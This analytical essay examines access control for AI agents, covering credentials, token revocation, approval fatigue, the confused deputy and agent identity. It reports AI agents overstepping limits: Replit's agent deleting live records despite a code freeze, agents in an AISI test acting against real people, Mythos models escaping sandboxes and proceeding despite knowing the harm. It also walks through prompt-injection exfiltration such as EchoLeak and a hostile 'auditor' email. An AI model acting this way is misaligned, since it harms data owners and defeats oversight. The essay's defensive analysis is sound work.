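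The difference in substrate matters mainly because software is easy to copy, which defeats the impossible-travel alert. The difference in legal standing is the most durable of the four. Better credentials could distinguish one copy of an agent from another, but they couldn't make any copy answerable in court, so the company needs to know who else is answerable for what the agent does.

### Where the survey figures come from

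Otsuka and colleagues cite three figures to show how badly companies are coping: there are 144 non-human identities for every human one, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys. All three figures come from companies that sell products for managing the problem.

The ratio comes from Entro, which sells security for non-human identities, meaning the accounts and credentials of programs of every kind. Cabra, Entro's director of product marketing, says the company analysed more than 27 million non-human identities in the first half of 2025, all belonging to its own customers. Entro Security's *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025) puts the ratio a year earlier at 92 to 1. Companies with unusually many machine accounts have more reason to buy Entro's product, so its customers may not be typical. Valenzuela puts the ratio for an average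 company at 50 to 1.

Cabra attributes the growth to software-building pipelines and connections to outside services as well as AI agents, so whichever ratio is more accurate, it isn't a count of agents alone. If anything, the figure supports doubts about the second premise, because it means companies' access controls were already handling far more programs than people.

Otsuka and colleagues take the two percentages from a 2026 report by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. Gravitee's (2026) announcement of the report describes a survey of 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents but mentions neither percentage, so the 750 may not be the sample behind them. Otsuka and colleagues also say the organisations outside the 21.9% use either shared keys or credentials inherited from people. That would put 32.5% in the inherited group, but only if each organisation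 gave a single answer, and a company with many agents could easily use both.

Two other surveys give some support for the general picture. *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which the identity software company Strata commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance, reports that 44% of respondents used or planned to use static API keys for agents, and 43% usernames and passwords. A static key doesn't change, but a company might still issue a separate one to each agent, so this figure doesn't measure the same thing as Gravitee's 45.6%. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 300 security executives, likewise found organisations applying human identity policies and shared credentials to agents. These sponsors all profit if the problem looks serious, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent surveys would be. It is still believable that many companies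 give agents borrowed or shared credentials, because that takes the least work.

### Service accounts got there first

A security engineer could accept all of this and still ask what is new, since companies have used service accounts for decades. The Monday sales script has run under one ever since its administrator gave it a credential and a few permissions. Hardware keys, consent screens and the threat of being fired have never applied to it.

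SP 800-207 counts programs like this among its "subjects", and Rose and colleagues expected a company's inventory of network users to include non-human entities that might act autonomously.

Section 5.7 of the same document, from August 2020, discusses agents that manage security, sometimes in place of a human administrator. Rose and colleagues assumed that most of these agents would authenticate somehow when they called other systems, but left open how. They thought the biggest risk was that an agent would mistake harmless activity for an attack or an attack for harmless activity, and they proposed regular retuning to reduce it. They also warned that an attacker might steal an agent's credentials and impersonate it. Attackers might also trick an agent, they warned, a risk very close to what people now call prompt injection.

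Access control is possible without a human requester, but the second premise could still mean that companies do it badly, and there is some evidence for that. Sophos' *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026), a survey by another security vendor, lists weak management of non-human identities as a factor in 41% of identity breaches. Cabra reports that 5.5% of the machine identities Entro examined on Amazon's cloud had full administrator privileges and nearly 9% had more access than they used. But these failings are older than AI agents and have familiar remedies, such as giving each program its own credential, an owner and an end date.

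An agent chooses its actions at run time, based on inputs its developer never saw. South contrasts this with ordinary software, where clicking a button is a clear instruction. An agent may get a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice and have to work out what the user wants and how much authority comes with the request.

The account's permissions and the programmer's code both limit what the Monday script can do. Suppose the account can read all 200 tables in the sales database, but the script queries only one. The other 199 are at risk only if someone steals the credential or changes the script. If the company gives the same account to the reporting agent, no code confines the agent to that one table. Anything that influences the model, including a sentence in a customer's email, could lead the agent to use the excess permissions and read the other tables.

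A service account also tends to do one job for the whole company, while an agent may serve many employees with different rights. If the agent's account can open everything that any of them may open, a junior salesperson could ask it for a file that only the finance director should see. South advises keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will receive its output, but no widely used protocol yet supports an agent shared by a group.

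However, the reply gives no reason to think that authenticating an agent is harder than authenticating a script, since a certificate can identify either program equally well. South expects companies will most likely begin with an "enhanced service account", whose token adds details such as the agent's model and version. Unforeseen input isn't new either. Every search engine receives queries its developers never saw, but those queries don't normally determine which of the company's systems the search engine will operate.

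How much this changes depends on how much freedom a company gives the agent. If the reporting agent can run only one approved query and message only one manager, it is hardly more dangerous than the script, and an ordinary service account is enough. If it can search shared folders, open email and message anyone, a service account still identifies the calling program, but the company must replace the limits that the script's code used to provide.

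## What changes when requests come at machine speed

A misbehaving account keeps working until the company notices the problem, decides what to do and cuts off access. This delay is often tolerable for an employee's account, because one person can open only so many files in ten minutes. The third premise is that an agent can do so much more in the same ten minutes that cutting off its access comes too late.

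### Counting the actions before a stop

Suppose the reporting agent starts copying customer records it doesn't need. The number of records it copies before it stops depends on its speed and on three delays:

actions before the stop = rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to revoke)

If an agent copies 20 records a minute, and the company needs ten minutes to notice, four to decide and one to revoke its access, the agent copies 300 records. Doubling either the agent's speed or the total delay would double that number.

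Revocation can be slow because of how services check tokens. An issuer often signs an access token and writes the expiry time into it, so that the sales database can check both without contacting the issuer. This saves time on every request, but the database will accept a withdrawn token until it expires. The number of requests the agent can still make with the token is at most its request rate multiplied by the token's remaining life. This limit holds even if nobody notices a problem, provided the agent can't renew the token. But agents often need renewal because a long task may outlast its first token, as South points out. The company then has to cut off renewal too.

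Okta's *Are you AI-ready?*, a post promoting the company's products, gives rates of 50 operations a minute for a typical application and 5,000 for an AI agent. At those rates, a one-hour token would allow the application 3,000 operations and the agent 300,000. The agent's token would have to expire after 36 seconds to limit the agent to 3,000 operations. Okta recommends tokens that last five to 15 minutes, which would still allow the agent 25,000 to 75,000 operations.

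| Time until access ends | Operations at 50 a minute | Operations at 5,000 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 30 | 3,000 |
| 5 minutes | 250 | 25,000 |
| 15 minutes | 750 | 75,000 |
| 1 hour | 3,000 | 300,000 |

Okta derived the higher rate, 5,000 requests a minute, from the limits that language-model providers place on their customers' requests, not from observing agents. One customer may run many agents. If a model takes three seconds to choose each action, a single agent working step by step performs 20 actions a minute, fewer than Okta's typical application. It would take 250 such agents to reach 5,000. However, an agent that can run code may write, in a single step, a loop that sends thousands of requests. The higher rate is therefore plausible for a large group of agents or for one that runs its own scripts, but not for a single agent that opens spreadsheets one at a time.

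Okta also claims that agents can make a company's attack surface, the set of points an attacker could exploit, 100 times larger. That number is just the ratio of the two rates. An agent that can reach two systems can damage only those two, however fast it works.

### Detection can take longer than revocation

Even a company that runs the model itself can be slow to stop an agent. The OpenAI agent that reached the internet in September 2026 ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). At 5,000 operations a minute, an agent could perform 750,000 operations in that time.

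OpenAI can now stop its models faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running on its research computers and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system goes down, model output also stops. At Okta's higher rate, an agent could complete about 2,900 operations in 35 seconds, roughly as many as the typical application completes in an hour.

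The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to find the problem. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Suppose the alert takes the full 30 minutes and staff need five more to decide whether to halt the agent. The agent could complete 150,000 operations before the alert, 25,000 during the decision and 2,900 during the halt. Issuing the alert after three minutes would cut the total by about three-quarters, while making the halt instant would cut it by less than 2%.

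Halting a model does not revoke its access. A halted model can't choose new actions, but a script it has already started on another machine may keep running with the script's own credentials. A company that uses a vendor's agent may not be able to halt the model, so it needs a way to block the agent's requests at the company's systems, such as the sales database and the mail server.

Detection is often slow in ordinary companies too. Okta reports that security teams receive 3,181 alerts a day and that 40% go uninvestigated. If nobody investigates an alert about an agent, the agent may keep operating until its token expires or someone complains.

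Long delays in revoking credentials can allow great harm even at ordinary request speeds, so they are a serious problem whether or not a company uses agents. Okta's *AI Agent Security* argues that the tokens stolen in the Salesloft Drift theft should have been revoked months earlier. They were revoked 12 days after the thieves' first known use of them. Even 50 operations a minute would add up to 864,000 in that time.

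### Sending a revocation to every service

Continuous access evaluation lets a service withdraw access during a session when circumstances change, without waiting for the token to expire. The service often learns about the change from another system through a shared security signal, a message in a format that both systems understand. The OpenID Foundation publishes a standard for these messages called the Shared Signals Framework. For the reporting agent, the process might go like this:

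1. The sales database subscribes in advance to messages from the company's sign-on service about the accounts that use the database.
2. A monitoring tool detects the agent reading tables it has never used before and alerts the sign-on service.
3. The sign-on service applies the company's policy and decides to end the agent's session.
4. It sends a signed message to every subscribed service.
5. The database verifies the signature, closes the agent's session and refuses its token from then on, even though the token hasn't expired.

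The NIST standard by Rose and colleagues provides for a similar sequence. It splits the policy decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out. If the engine withdraws an earlier approval, the administrator signals the enforcement point to shut down the connection.

The message that a token has been revoked takes time to reach the database, a lag called propagation delay. It may wait in a queue, or the database may collect messages only at intervals. If the message takes ten seconds to arrive, an agent working at 5,000 operations a minute completes about 833 more. If the database collects messages once a minute, the agent may complete up to 5,000. A mail server that never subscribed to these messages will accept the token until it expires. The database could avoid the delay by checking the token with the issuer on every request,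 but the issuer would then have to answer 5,000 queries a minute, and the agent's work would stop whenever the issuer was unavailable.

SP 800-207 lets the company decide how often to evaluate trust and allows it to rely on an evaluation made "sometime recently". If the company treats ten minutes as recent, one evaluation covers 500 operations by the typical application and 50,000 by the agent.

The tenet that allows new checks during a session also lets the company choose what triggers them. Rose and colleagues mention a timer as one option, but a faster requester can do more between timed checks. A rule that requires a new check whenever the agent requests a new table works equally well at any speed. The company could also require one after every 500 operations, which the agent would reach every six seconds. Rose and colleagues want such policies to balance security against availability,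 usability and cost, so the standard allows stricter rules for agents.

### Asking a person to approve each action

A company can avoid relying on quick revocation by having a person approve risky actions before they happen, but it then needs enough reviewers. If 1% of 5,000 actions a minute need review, 50 requests arrive every minute. At 30 seconds per request, 25 reviewers would have to work without pause. A real team would need more people, because requests arrive unevenly and reviewers take breaks. The typical application, at 50 actions a minute, would take up a quarter of one reviewer's time.

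Under Okta's own assumptions, two reviewers could keep up with 5,000 operations a minute, although Okta concludes that human oversight is impossible at that speed. It assumes that only five operations in 10,000 need review, such as deletions and financial transactions. That comes to 2.5 reviews a minute, or 75 seconds of work each minute if a review takes 30 seconds. The share of actions that need review matters as much as the speed, and a company can reduce that share by limiting what the agent can do.

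Reviewers may stop paying attention even when there are enough of them. South expects users to face thousands of authorization requests as agents spread, and to start approving them by reflex. Anthropic observed this with its programming agent, Claude Code, which by default asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

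Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, so they were willing to refuse when they had a whole plan to consider.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and did equally well in long sessions.

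The testers weren't protecting their own code, so people with their own systems at stake might do better. But low stakes don't easily explain the drop from 17% to 5%, since the stakes were just as low at the start of a session. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was making the automated check the default.

Anthropic's data from real use also favor the automated check. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting production data, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because a model graded the harm and the users in the two groups may have been doing different work.

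Many users also avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

An automated check can keep up with an agent, but it makes more mistakes per hour as the agent speeds up. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous. At 5,000 actions a minute, an agent would attempt 30 dangerous actions an hour. A check that catches 89% would miss about three of them, while reviewers who catch 13.6% would miss about 26.

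### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 an AI agent from Replit, which offers agents for building software, deleted 1,206 records about executives from a live database. Okta reports that the deletion took seconds and happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent had explicit instructions not to make changes. Nobody had broken in, and the agent's credentials were valid.

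Okta blames speed for the loss of 1,206 records and claims that the agent executed thousands of commands a minute. But one database command can delete every record in a table. If the agent used such a command, it would have done the same damage at one command a minute.

Speed would matter more if the agent deleted the records one at a time. At 5,000 a minute, it would finish in about 14 seconds, before anyone could intervene. At 50 a minute, it would take 24 minutes, and someone who stopped it after five would save 956 records.

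Excessive permission explains the loss in both cases. The freeze was only an instruction, so the agent could ignore it, and its credentials still allowed it to delete live data. Removing the agent's permission to change the live database during the freeze would have blocked the deletion at any speed. Okta itself makes part of this point when it criticises the system for giving the agent the same standing access a person might have.

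### Scripts and trading systems were already fast

Speed alone does not defeat access controls, which held up against fast software long before AI agents. A nightly backup script can copy millions of records, and automated trading systems send orders faster than anyone can read them.

An administrator can review a backup script once and then let it run at full speed every night. The administrator can review the reporting agent's actual steps only after it has taken them, which is too late to prevent harm. Speed is therefore a greater problem for an agent than for a script, even when both send the same number of requests.

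Trading systems are more like agents because they also choose actions while they run. Trading firms limit the size of orders and the total amount at risk, and software checks each order against these limits before sending it. This works well partly because every order has a value in money, so a single limit can cover many different trades. An agent's actions have no common unit. Reading a sales figure and emailing a customer list may each count as one operation, so a company needs separate limits for different kinds of action.

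### Limits that work at any speed

A rate limit restricts how many operations an agent can perform in a given time. If the sales database accepts only 50 requests a minute from the reporting agent, a one-hour token allows at most 3,000 operations, even if the agent could send 5,000 a minute. The limit also slows the agent's work, so a job of 6,000 requests would take two hours instead of 72 seconds.

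Under a rate limit, the possible harm keeps growing until the company reacts. A budget limits the total, for example to 400 records read and one message sent per report, however long the company takes to react. But the company has to keep one count for all copies of the agent, because 100 copies with separate budgets could send 100 messages. A tight budget may also stop the agent when it has good reason to read more, such as when a region's figures are missing, but raising the budget allows more harm.

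Large services already check limits on every request. ZenML, a company that makes machine-learning tools, describes how OpenAI checks a customer's rate limit and, once it is used up, draws on any available credits so that the customer keeps working without noticing the change. When an agent uses up a security budget, the system should instead stop the agent and alert someone. Anthropic describes a safeguard of this kind in Claude Code, which goes back to asking the user for approval if its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

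A company can also make actions reversible, which gives it more time to detect a mistake. The sales database could keep deleted records for 30 days, so an administrator could restore them the next morning. The mail server could hold the agent's messages for ten minutes before sending them. Keeping deleted records requires extra storage, and holding messages delays urgent ones. Neither measure can undo a disclosure once an outsider has seen a customer list.

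Even with these limits, people still need to approve actions that are both serious and irreversible. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. But the limits can make approval requests rare enough for people to read them. If the reporting agent can read sales figures freely within its budget and needs approval only for its one email, the employee gets a single request per report and can check the summary and the recipient's address before the email is sent.

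## When a properly identified agent does the wrong thing

Even if the company gives the reporting agent its own certificate, a token that expires within minutes and a limit on how much it can read, the agent can still send the sales file to the wrong person. The fourth premise is that verifying who made a request doesn't show whether the action is proper. Programmers encountered this problem decades before language models, in a program that did exactly what its code specified.

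### The confused deputy

In the late 1970s, the company Tymshare sold computer time to outside users. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what happened to its billing records, with minor details changed.

Users could run a shared compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on which language features people used. It stored these in a file in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The directory also held the billing records.

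One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for its debugging information. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system checked the compiler's licence, which covered the whole directory, and allowed the request. The debugging information overwrote the billing records.

The operating system identified the compiler correctly, and the compiler had the permission it used. Nobody had stolen a password or impersonated anyone. The problem arose because the compiler "serves two masters", in Hardy's words, drawing authority from both the user who ran it and the licence. It had no way to specify that it was writing the statistics under the licence and the debugging information on the user's behalf. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for a purpose its owner never intended.

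*Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, attributes the failure to "too much ambient authority", meaning permissions that apply to everything a program does, whatever the purpose of each action. The engineers granted the licence so that the compiler could write statistics, but it also applied to any other file the compiler tried to write.

Hardy explains why the obvious fixes fail. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users sometimes had good reason to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to the system directory, but some users had legitimate access to it. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The engineers then added a command that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities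 to use. That would have stopped this mistake, but some programs needed more than two authorities.

Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and nothing else in the directory. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the output file. Users without access to the billing records could not pass the compiler a capability for them.

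The code for writing debugging information was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became dangerous when the engineers later added the licence. Similarly, a reporting agent may be harmless while it can only read outside email, but become a risk once somebody also lets it send messages.

### Every check passes

Suppose the sales employee asks for the usual quarterly summary. One region's figures are missing, so the reporting agent searches the employee's inbox for an explanation. It finds an email from an outsider who claims to be an auditor and asks for the complete sales file. The agent attaches the file to a reply and sends it. The company's systems run these checks along the way:

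| Check | What it confirms |
|---|---|
| Agent's certificate | The request comes from the company's reporting agent |
| Access token | The token is genuine and still valid |
| Database permission | The agent may read the sales file |
| Mail permission | The agent may send messages for this employee |
| Network rule | The agent may connect to the mail server |

All five checks correctly pass, but none of them tests whether the employee wanted this file sent to this address. The outsider doesn't need a credential because the agent uses its own.

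In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe a similar case, in which an assistant writes a report from approved records and sends it to a chosen recipient. They treat reading the records and releasing the report as separate decisions, because permission to read a document need not include permission to send it. They also separate information from authority. A document may supply facts for the report, and a trusted directory may supply the recipient's address, but neither can approve a further disclosure. The agent should therefore have done no more with the supposed auditor's email than mention it to the employee.

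An action can also become improper after someone has approved it. Zhou and Zhang point out that a message may still be waiting to go out when its approval is withdrawn or the contact changes. If a report is approved on Thursday and the manager moves to a competitor on Friday, the agent's certificate will still be valid when the agent sends the report on Monday.

The reporting agent is harder to protect than the compiler because text in the inbox can influence any step the agent takes, while the compiler's user could influence only the choice of one file, through an option its programmers had built for that purpose. Capabilities also help less if they are broad. Suppose the employee gives the agent one capability to read the sales file and another to send mail to anyone. Both are reasonable for the task, but hostile text can lead the agent to mail the sales data to an attacker. A mail capability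 that works only for the manager's address would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent whenever the report has to go to someone else.

### One log entry, three possible causes

After the theft, the mail server's log shows that the reporting agent, working for this employee, sent the sales file to an outside address at 10:42. An outsider's planted instruction could have produced that entry, but so could a misreading. The employee might have asked the agent to send the file to "Dana", meaning the manager, and the agent might have chosen a customer with the same name. The agent might also have pursued its task by means nobody authorised. For example, if the manager's mailbox was full, it might have sent the file to the manager's private address despite instructions to keep company data inside the company.

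**Planted instructions.** The best-known case in an office product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a company's email and documents. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* reports that an attacker with no credentials could extract internal data with a single crafted email. The user didn't have to click anything, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), which gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

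Security researchers at Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025 (Willison, 2025). *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Field Effect, 2025) dates the fix to May. Microsoft made it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Nobody has found evidence that criminals used EchoLeak, so it shows that an outsider can exploit an agent's valid access in a widely used product, but not how often this happens. In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to attack agents this way.

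Willison, a programmer who has followed these attacks across about a dozen products, calls the dangerous combination a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. The reporting agent has all three once it can read the sales database and the inbox and send email. Removing any one would stop this kind of theft. For example, the company could keep the agent out of the inbox and have the employee explain the missing figures.

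*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all the variables stored on the computer and exposed live passwords. No attacker was involved, and the computer's settings allowed the assistant to read the passwords.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. That many cases are hard to dismiss as isolated accidents, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many agents were running. Cyera also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a product for controlling agents.

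In July 2026, agents in a UK AI Security Institute test took unsanctioned actions against real people outside the test while trying to complete their task, but AISI (2026) found no real-world harm. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape sandboxes in controlled tests.

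Both organisations had removed some of the usual protections, so these results don't predict how often a sales department's agent would overstep. But the difference between models matters for access control. Mythos 5 went outside the sandbox more than twelve times as often as Mythos 5.2. If a company replaced one model with the other and kept the agent's name, certificate and permissions, its access checks would allow and deny the same requests for both.

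It is not always clear whether an agent misread its task or used unauthorised means to complete it. The coding assistant may have had no indication that the other variables were off limits, or it may have had one and gone ahead to finish the review. Replit's agent is easier to classify because it deleted live records despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Completing the task doesn't show that the agent acted properly, since the manager may receive a perfect summary from an agent that also copied the sales file somewhere it shouldn't have.

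A rule that keeps the sales file inside the company blocks the email whether the cause is a hostile outsider, a confused agent or an overzealous one. Afterwards, the company needs to know the cause to decide whether to filter incoming text, write clearer instructions or stop using the model. Finding the cause requires a record of what the agent read and was told, which a log of permitted requests doesn't contain.

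### Employees get deceived too

A security manager might reply that none of this is new. Fraudsters trick employees into emailing files every day, and some employees steal data on purpose. In both cases the credentials are valid and the action is wrong. Companies still use employee accounts, but they train staff, watch for unusual behaviour, limit access and accept some losses.

The reply is right that the fourth premise applies to people, and the premise also applied to Tymshare's compiler. Whether agents need different controls depends on whether the measures that keep human error and misconduct tolerable work as well for agents.

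#### Deterrence

The threat of punishment can deter an employee tempted to sell the customer list, but it can't deter an agent, only the agent's owner. Even the owner's liability is uncertain. Otsuka and colleagues report that, as of April 2026, no jurisdiction had established a framework for deciding who is liable when an autonomous agent causes harm.

People often hold back from an action because they know it would hurt someone. That knowledge may not restrain a model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulations, Mythos 5 frequently went ahead even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Asking an agent whether its plan is acceptable is therefore a poor substitute for a control that can block the plan.

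Warning an agent may not have a lasting effect either. An employee reprimanded for leaking a password will probably remember it. Udinmwen reports leaks across ten sessions and writes that agents lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings. A company can partly make up for this by adding the warning to the agent's standing instructions, but the agent may not follow them every time.

Deterrence is still the weakest of the differences between agents and employees. The threat of punishment does little to stop an employee whom a fraudster has deceived, because that employee doesn't know they are doing anything punishable. Agents also lack some common motives for theft, such as debt or a job offer from a competitor.

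#### Copies with the same flaw

If an outsider sends the same fraudulent request to 1,000 employees and each has a 3% chance of complying, about 30 will comply. Hundreds of others will notice something wrong, and one of them may warn the security team.

Now suppose the outsider sends the request to 1,000 copies of one agent, and its wording has a 3% chance of working on the underlying model. In the simplest case, all 1,000 copies comply or none do. The average number that comply is still 30, but a single attempt is less likely to fool any of them than it would be with 1,000 employees, where the outsider is almost certain to fool somebody. However, the outsider can get access to the same model and practise in private. If they try 100 different wordings, each with an independent 3% chance, the probability that at least one works is about 95%. They can then send that wording to every copy. Practising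 on employees would be much riskier because some would report the failed attempts.

Real copies of a model behave less uniformly than in the all-or-nothing case, because their instructions, permissions and safeguards differ between companies, and the same model can respond differently to the same text. But their errors are still more likely to happen together than errors by people.

Shared software also makes a flaw in agents faster to fix than a bad habit among employees, because one central change can correct every copy. Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak vulnerability for all its customers with changes on its own servers.

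#### Telling instructions from data

The most important difference between an employee and an agent is what each treats as an order. An employee who opens a supplier's invoice and finds a line asking for the customer list knows that the supplier isn't the boss. Fraudsters often pretend to be the boss because they have to change the employee's belief about who is asking.

Conventional software keeps instructions separate from data by design. The Monday script's commands are in its code, and a customer's name is a value it copies into a report, even if the name looks like a command. Zhou and Zhang contrast such software with agents, which work out their next steps from text that mixes instructions with outside material. The employee's request and the supposed auditor's email both reach the model as text. Developers can label the email as untrusted and train the model to ignore orders in it,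 which may work most of the time, but the model still has to judge which instructions to ignore in each new text.

Attackers can still get past that judgement in current models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* simulates attacks on agents doing office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and reports successes against leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells protection against AI risks and promotes the benchmark on its high success rates, so its figures probably overstate what an ordinary attacker achieves. Even so, they are evidence that better models have not yet solved the problem.

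People make the same mistake, but agents are so much more prone to it that a company should treat them differently. A company can reasonably let a trained employee read outside email and send files, because the employee will usually recognise an order from a stranger. It has less reason to give an agent both permissions without a further control, such as checking each outgoing message or limiting who the agent can send to.

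A company also has advantages with agents that it lacks with people. It can record everything an agent reads, test it on a task a thousand times before using it, and limit it to sending information to a single recipient, which an employee might find insulting. The comparison with insiders therefore supports applying the precautions companies already take with employees, but it is a poor reason to give agents as much freedom.

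### What a valid identity is still good for

Otsuka and colleagues observe that a workload credential authenticates "the container and not the content". It can prove that a trusted program sent a request even when hostile text has changed the program's goal. This is a reason to add other checks while keeping the credential, because three useful things depend on it.

Attribution is the ability to trace an action to whoever took it. If the reporting agent has its own identity, the log shows that the agent, not the employee, sent the 10:42 email. Investigators can then check what the agent had read by 10:41 and find the supposed auditor's message.

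Revocation also becomes more precise, because the company can cut off one agent while the employee and the other agents keep working. But if the cause is a flaw in the model, every other agent that uses the model has the same flaw, so the company needs to know which agents those are.

The third benefit is a limit on damage, since a company can attach permissions to an identity. If an agent has its own identity and can read only one table of the sales database, it can leak only that table, even if the employee's account can read many more. The limit holds even if nobody discovers why the agent went wrong. The agent can still leak that one table, though, and a reporting agent's table holds the figures an outsider would want.

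## What it means to identify an agent

A company that gives the reporting agent its own identity has to decide what the name on the credential refers to. It could be the language model, the agent as the sales department configured it, or the one copy that was running at 10:42. Engineers have used OAuth's client identifiers without always being clear whether they mean a piece of software or one running instance of it. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a discussion of these identifiers at the November 2026 meeting in San Francisco of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

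### Four things a credential can name

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four kinds of identity and warn that confusing them leads to solutions that don't fit the problem. The first is the model, meaning its weights (the numbers it learned in training), architecture and training history. Every company that uses the same weights shares this identity. The developer may publish a model card describing the model's training data and intended uses, but the card doesn't prove that the model answering a request is the one described. A company needs the weight files to compute a cryptographic fingerprint of them, and it usually doesn't have those files when it rents the model from a vendor.

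The configured agent is a model plus the system prompt, tools and credentials somebody gave it for a job. The sales department's reporting agent and the legal department's contract reader can use the same model and still be different agents. Administrators usually mean the configured agent when they write an access rule. It is also easy to alter, since anyone with editing rights can change the prompt or add a tool.

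A running instance is one execution of the agent in a particular process or container on a particular machine. It ends when the process stops.

The last candidate is the authority that someone has delegated to the agent, such as a token that lets it read this quarter's figures for one employee. Otsuka and colleagues note that this differs in kind from the other candidates, because a model, a configured agent or an instance can each hold delegated authority.

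Some awkward cases show why one name is rarely enough.

| Case | Model | Configured agent | Running instance | Lent authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies run at once | Same | Same | 1,000 instances | One shared grant or 1,000 separate ones |
| Someone edits the system prompt | Same | Changed | New if the agent restarts | Same until the company withdraws it |
| The company replaces the model | Different | Changed, often under the old name | New if the agent restarts | Same until the company withdraws it |
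| A sub-agent runs for ten seconds | Often the same as its parent's | New if it has its own instructions | New if it has its own process | Should be no broader than its parent's |

Suppose one of the 1,000 instances reads a hostile email and starts copying customer records. If every instance signs in as "reporting-agent", the company can stop the compromised one only by stopping all of them. Giving each instance its own name would solve that, but the company can't feasibly write access rules for 1,000 names that will be gone in an hour. The practical answer is to attach permissions to the configured agent and record the instance in the log.

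A company must also decide whether changing an agent's system prompt changes its identity. If the identity includes a fingerprint of the prompt, correcting a spelling mistake creates a new agent that needs its permissions granted again. But someone can rewrite a reporting agent into a general assistant with the same name and access if the identity leaves out the prompt. The company could instead keep the name, store the prompt's version as a separate attribute, and require a review only when a change adds tools or widens the agent's job.

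The same approach works for a replaced model. Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 had different sandbox results, which is a good reason to record the version. But if a vendor runs the model, the company depends on the vendor to report the version truthfully and announce updates.

*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving a short-lived sub-agent a new identifier for each execution, even one that lasts seconds, with a verifiable link to the parent agent. The link lets an investigator trace the sub-agent's actions after it has gone. The credential should be short-lived too. If a sub-agent finishes in ten seconds but its certificate lasts an hour, anyone who copied the certificate's key could use it for another 3,590 seconds.

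Not every service needs all this information. Flanagan notes that settling liability, blocking malicious traffic and serving agents more efficiently require different facts, and that some of these purposes may not require identifying the agent. The sales database may need only confirmation that the requester is allowed to read one table. The company's investigators need much more, but they can keep it in their own records. Flanagan worries mainly about privacy, because identifiers that stay the same across services could let outsiders piece together what an agent's user is trying to do.

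### How a program gets its first credential

A program that needs a credential to prove its identity seems to need an earlier credential in order to get one. An administrator can break the circle by pasting a password into the program's settings, but then anyone who can read the settings has the password. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of open standards for workload identity that avoids the problem, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIRE inspects the program from outside instead of asking it for a secret. For the reporting agent, the process would go like this:

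1. An administrator registers the agent with the SPIRE server. The entry contains an identifier, made up of the company's domain and a path such as "sales/reporting-agent", and the properties the program must have. Here it must run on one of the sales department's servers, under a particular system account, from a particular container image.
2. The server checks the machine. A small helper program on each machine contacts the server and proves which machine it is running on. On a rented cloud machine, the proof can be a document signed by the cloud provider. On the company's own hardware, it can come from a security chip. (SPIRE's name for the helper is also "agent", though it has nothing to do with language models.)
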